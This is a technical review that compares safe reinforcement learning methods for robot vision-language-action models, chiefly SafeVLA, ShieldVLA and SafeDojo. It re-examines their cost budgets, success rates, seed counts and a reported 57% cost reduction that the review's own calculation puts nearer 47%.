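Tayal and Nambi compared SafeVLA with their own method, ShieldVLA, on five simulated tasks. In the simplest, a small network steers a constant-speed car past round obstacles. Two others, search and fetch, come from SafeVLA's benchmark and use the SPOC model. The last two use large pretrained models. OmniVLA drives a TurtleBot to a colored ball with an obstacle in the way, and OpenVLA-OFT moves a robot arm to a target past an upright cylinder.

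The table compares the average cost over 200 test attempts with the budgets that Tayal and Nambi list. The last column is for a version of ShieldVLA that learned from a plain collision signal.

| Task | Listed budget | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | ShieldVLA, collision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3.0 | 2.66 | 1.30 | Not reported |
| TurtleBot | 3.0 | 14.6 | 6.90 | 2.80 |
| Search | 2.32 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
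| Fetch | 8.67 | 8.98 | 5.50 | 7.14 |
| Arm | 2.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 | 1.20 |

SafeVLA stayed within the listed budget on the car and search tasks and exceeded it by about 4% on fetch. On the two tasks with large models, its cost was nearly five and nearly seven times the budget. ShieldVLA also exceeded the budget on those two tasks, but by less. Only the collision-signal version stayed within budget on every task where it has a result. Tayal and Nambi treat it as the weaker version because it succeeded much less often than the standard version with the TurtleBot (31% against 54%) and the arm. On fetch, it succeeded more often (60% against 49%).

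These results don't establish that Lagrangian PPO fails on large models. Tayal and Nambi list the budgets among ShieldVLA's settings and don't say whether SafeVLA trained with the same ones. They also report only one result per task for SafeVLA, but use three training seeds for ShieldVLA.

The two large misses are also hard to interpret. The TurtleBot's test attempts could run to 400 steps, four times the training limit. If they did, its cost of 14.6 is about 3.65 per 100 steps, which is a fifth over budget rather than almost five times the budget. The arm's cost of 13.4 is less clear. Touching the cylinder ends an attempt, so a count of contact steps could never exceed 1. Unless the evaluation let attempts continue after contact, the cost must measure something else, such as time spent too close to the cylinder.

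Tayal and Nambi's comparison probably uses Zhang and colleagues' own SafeVLA policies for search and fetch rather than newly trained ones, although Tayal and Nambi say that all methods trained for the same number of steps. SafeVLA's fetch costs in the comparison are 8.98 in unchanged houses, 15.1 with new colors, 8.33 with new lighting and 12.66 with several changes together. Zhang and colleagues published 8.98, 15.34, 8.52 and 12.50. Fetch costs vary so much between attempts that a separately trained policy would be unlikely to match all four within about 2%. Agreement on these tasks adds little evidence that another team can reproduce the training.

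Tayal and Nambi say they adopted SafeVLA's exact policy update, but they list rollouts of 1,024 by 128 steps, while Zhang and colleagues list 32 by 128. If 1,024 and 32 are the numbers of simulated robots, each of Tayal and Nambi's updates used 32 times as much data, and a search run contained about 114 updates instead of 3,700.

Tayal and Nambi don't count an attempt with a violation as a success, so they report a search success rate of 59% for SafeVLA, compared with 86.5% in the original evaluation. If both numbers describe the same policy, it broke a rule in almost a third of its otherwise successful searches, even though its average cost was under the budget.

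### The 57% reduction

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. Their main table gives a smaller reduction:

| Task | Reduction from the printed costs | Reduction if the car's cost is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 51% | 100% |
| TurtleBot | 53% | 53% |
| Search | 21% | 21% |
| Fetch | 39% | 39% |
| Arm | 74% | 74% |
| Average | 47% | 57% |

The advertised average reduction matches a cost of zero on the car task, which is also the figure in the paper's text. But the cost in the main table is 1.3, and the average over three seeds is 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.43. In a separate test that raised the threshold at which ShieldVLA treats a situation as dangerous, cost fell from 4.24 at a threshold of 0 to 0.08 at 0.15, so a cost near zero at the usual setting of 0.2 would fit that trend. The text and the table probably describe different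 runs. The three-seed result is the better estimate, and it makes the average reduction about 47%.

The 47% also depends on the choice of baseline, and would be much smaller against the one with the lowest cost. Tayal and Nambi call SafeVLA the strongest published baseline, and it succeeded more often than VisionCBF, an earlier method of Tayal's, on four of the five tasks. But VisionCBF had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five, and on search its cost of 1.22 was also below ShieldVLA's 1.44.

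ShieldVLA's lead in cost on search is less clear than the paper claims. The paper describes the variation between seeds as small relative to its lead on every task, but here the lead is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.23. If SafeVLA's result varies as much between seeds, the lead is only about 1.4 standard errors. The lead in success on search, 9 points with a standard deviation of 3, is more convincing.

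### The gate against a Lagrangian penalty

ShieldVLA trains its policy on task reward alone where its safety network detects no danger, and trains it only to become safer everywhere else.

Tayal and Nambi replaced the gate with a Lagrangian penalty on the TurtleBot task to separate the gate's effect from that of the safety network. The penalty used the same safety network in every situation, and its multiplier followed the same dual ascent rule.

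| Method | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Lagrangian penalty with the safety network | 33% | 7.80 |
| Gate with the safety network | 54% | 6.90 |

Tayal and Nambi attribute the improvement to the gate. The table supports this for success, which rose by 21 points when the gate replaced the penalty, but not for cost. Most of the drop in cost from 14.6 to 6.90 had already happened with the ordinary penalty, so that part came from the better safety signal. Developers who want to keep a multiplier could therefore replace a simple collision count with a learned safety score and leave the rest of the training loop unchanged. However, the test covers only one task, and the penalty version has only one reported run.

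The safety signal also has weaknesses. A vision-language model with eight billion parameters scores each camera image for several kinds of danger, and a calibration step turns the scores into a margin that is positive when the scene looks safe. On the search task, the scores distinguished images from safe and unsafe attempts with an AUROC of 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test probably understates the scorer's ability, because it labels every image in an unsafe attempt as unsafe, including the harmless ones. The low AUROC still helps explain why the plain collision signal did about as well on that task, with 65% success against 68%.

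When tested with new colors, new lighting or both, ShieldVLA stayed within its search and fetch budgets in all six settings, while SafeVLA exceeded them in five. Tayal and Nambi suggest that an unfamiliar image makes the safety network more cautious, so the gate switches to recovery sooner. But they also say that the deployed policy runs without a safety filter, in which case the gate should have no effect during a test. Training with the gate may instead have taught the policy to keep farther from obstacles, which would still help when the colors change.

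### SafeVLA on a seven-billion-parameter model

*SafeDojo* ran SafeVLA's recipe on its version of OpenVLA-OFT, which has seven billion parameters. The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, comes from *VLSA* and has 16 tabletop tasks in which a robot arm must move objects without touching an obstacle. Every policy started from the same demonstration-trained model, and every reinforcement learning method made the same number of policy updates.

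*SafeDojo* trains policies in a learned video model with 14 billion parameters. Two other baselines, WMPO and WoVR, also train in a video model but have no safety constraint. AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA*, corrects the policy's actions as the robot moves, without changing the policy.

The table averages the results for the 16 tasks with obstacles placed near the target. The per-task percentages are all multiples of two, which implies 50 attempts per task and 800 per method.

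| Method | Task success | Success without contact | Attempts with contact | Contact steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 18.2 |
| PPO on reward alone | 54.1% | 39.9% | 38.6% | 19.4 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 16.1 |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 10.8 |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 15.4 |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 20.2 |
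| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% | 10.6 |

The most useful comparison for Lagrangian PPO is between SafeVLA and PPO trained on reward alone. Both completed about 54% of attempts, but SafeVLA touched the obstacle in about a quarter fewer attempts. SafeVLA still did better when the team moved the obstacles to new positions along the arm's path without retraining, succeeding without contact in 49.5% of attempts, against 43.3% for PPO. Across both sets of obstacles, its advantage on this measure was 5.7 percentage points, about three standard errors if chance in the test attempts were the only source of variation.

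This is good evidence that the constraint can help a large model without reducing task success, but the effect is much smaller than in SafeVLA's simulated houses. Contact steps were 17% lower than with PPO, whereas safety cost fell by more than 80% in the houses. Fewer attempts involved contact, but contact lasted longer on average when it occurred, about 56 steps against 50.

Short training may explain part of the gap. The *SafeDojo* runs used 20 to 100 policy updates, compared with roughly 3,700 in SafeVLA's search run. If the baseline kept SafeVLA's starting multiplier of 0.001 and learning rate of 0.035, and used Adam, the multiplier could have reached about 0.7 after 20 updates and 3.5 after 100. Cost would then have had less than half the total weight throughout a 20-update run. *SafeDojo* reports neither the baseline's cost budget nor its multiplier settings, so the results can't show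 whether the baseline met its constraint.

*SafeDojo* beat SafeVLA by 8.3 points on success without contact, mainly because it completed more tasks. The two methods touched the obstacle in nearly the same share of attempts, 27.3% for *SafeDojo* and 28.8% for SafeVLA. With the obstacles in new positions, SafeVLA touched them slightly less often, in 24.1% of attempts against 26.3%. *SafeDojo* had a clearer safety gain in contact time, which was a third shorter per attempt near the target.

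Some of the advantage may also come from differences in training. The team used its own method to optimize a separate checkpoint for each task, but it refers to a single SafeVLA checkpoint for a suite of four tasks. If SafeVLA was trained on all four tasks at once, it had a harder learning problem.

*VLSA* objects that constrained training enforces nothing while the robot is running. On this benchmark, the AEGIS filter, which acts at run time, prevented more contact than any training method, but the robot completed only a third of its tasks. The study did not test AEGIS on a policy trained with a constraint.

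### Did the adaptive multiplier help?

*SafeDojo* also tested the effect of updating the multiplier λ on the one task where it reports meeting its budget on predicted cost. The full method, with λ starting at 0.3, succeeded without contact in 48% of attempts, compared with 46% when λ was held fixed. This is a difference of one attempt, since each version had 50. Overall task success was higher with λ fixed, at 68% against 60%.

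The starting value had a much larger effect:

| Starting λ | Success without contact |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 26% |

The starting value of λ mattered because λ changed too slowly to adjust during the run. With the final predicted cost 0.099 under the budget, each update lowers λ by $0.05\times0.099\approx0.005$, so 20 updates would change it by only 0.1. The *SafeDojo* team also attributes the sensitivity to the small number of updates. The method therefore behaved much like training with a fixed penalty, and the team had to search for a good weight, which the multiplier is supposed to make unnecessary.

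The team chose 0.2 after these tests, which used one of the benchmark's 16 tasks. The 58% for that task is probably a little too high, because choosing a value by its test results favors lucky scores, as choosing the best of several checkpoints does.

Removing the constraint lowered success on this task from 60% to 40%. The team attributes the drop to collisions, which block the arm, loosen its grip and push the target away. Similarly, in SafeVLA's houses, getting stuck against furniture hurt both the task and safety. So neither study has tested Lagrangian PPO with a large model on a task that is much harder to do safely.

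### Trials on a physical arm

*SafeVLA* reported no success or violation rate for its physical trial. *SafeDojo* reported the first such rates for the approach, using Franka arms on five tasks with a box in the way. The tasks were moving a bowl to a plate, choosing an apple from several objects, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks with one arm, and stacking blocks with two arms. Each method made ten attempts per task.

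| Method | Successes in 50 attempts | Successes without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10 | 5 |
| PPO on reward alone | 18 | 7 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| *SafeDojo* | 38 | 35 |

SafeVLA succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts and reward-only PPO in 18, but 18 of SafeVLA's successes involved no contact, compared with 7 of PPO's. That difference of 11 safe successes is about 2.6 standard errors. WMPO and WoVR, the unconstrained methods that improved most at the tasks, touched the box in about two-thirds of their successful attempts.

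Fifty attempts are few, and the team itself advises caution for that reason. The 95% interval for the share of SafeVLA's successes without contact runs from 68% to 99%. The team describes how it adapted its own system to the physical arms, but not how it trained SafeVLA and the other methods that need a live simulator on the toaster and two-armed stacking tasks. The trials record only whether the robot touched the box, not a cost per attempt, so they can't be compared with a budget.

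One SafeVLA checkpoint for four simulated tasks made 4,282 unsafe attempts during training, each of which would have been a real collision on a physical arm. The recordings used for *SafeDojo* contain 750 unsafe attempts, also for four tasks.

### Work that uses other methods

Most newer work on robot safety uses other methods and doesn't run Lagrangian PPO for comparison. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the large model frozen and trains a small policy to adjust its movements around obstacles. The small policy is trained using PPO with a collision penalty whose weight is set for each stage of training, so there is no budget or Lagrange multiplier. Across six simulated settings with obstacles, the robot succeeded without collision in 52.8% of attempts, compared with 23.7% for the best version of AEGIS. Zou and colleagues discuss SafeVLA but don't include it in their simulation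 comparison.

Freezing the pretrained weights preserves the pretrained skills, so training needs no KL anchor. But the small policy needs the position and dimensions of every nearby obstacle, which SafeVLA's robot has to infer from its cameras. The small policy still collided in about a fifth of attempts.

A shared measure of harm would make studies easier to compare, but Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that SafeVLA's cost exists only in its own environment. They instead score recorded attempts on two existing benchmarks against physical limits, such as a contact force of 200 newtons or a 5 mm shift in an object the robot should leave alone. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop attempts, yet broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of them. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful attempts broke a limit.

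Fan and colleagues also used these scores to make the large model π0.5 safer. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of attempts to favor the better one. The share of attempts within all limits, averaged over three training seeds, rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, so unsafe attempts fell by nearly 40% without a Lagrange multiplier. But this method cannot target a chosen level of harm, which is the main thing a cost budget adds.

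### Budgets, costs and seeds side by side

The table lists the results for constrained training on large models, with SafeVLA's original search run for comparison. Cost units differ between studies, so each cost can be compared only with the budget in its own row.

| Run | Model | Budget | Measured cost | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA's original search run | SPOC, about 19 million parameters plus encoders | 2.32 | 1.85 | One result |
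| SafeVLA with the TurtleBot, by Tayal and Nambi | OmniVLA | 3.0, if it used the listed value | 14.6 | One result |
| SafeVLA with the arm, by Tayal and Nambi | OpenVLA-OFT, 7 billion | 2.0, if it used the listed value | 13.4 | One result |
| ShieldVLA with the arm | OpenVLA-OFT, 7 billion | 2.0 | 3.50 | Three |
| SafeVLA on SafeLIBERO, by *SafeDojo* | OpenVLA-OFT, 7 billion | Not given | 16.1 contact steps | One result per task |
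| *SafeDojo* on one SafeLIBERO task | OpenVLA-OFT, 7 billion | 0.2, on predicted cost | 0.101 predicted, 8.72 contact steps | One result |

No run of Lagrangian PPO on a large model has both a confirmed budget and more than one training seed. Such a test would be feasible, since Tayal and Nambi trained their method on the arm task in about 192 GPU-hours. If Lagrangian PPO needed similar compute, five seeds would take roughly 960 GPU-hours, less than half of what five search runs would need.
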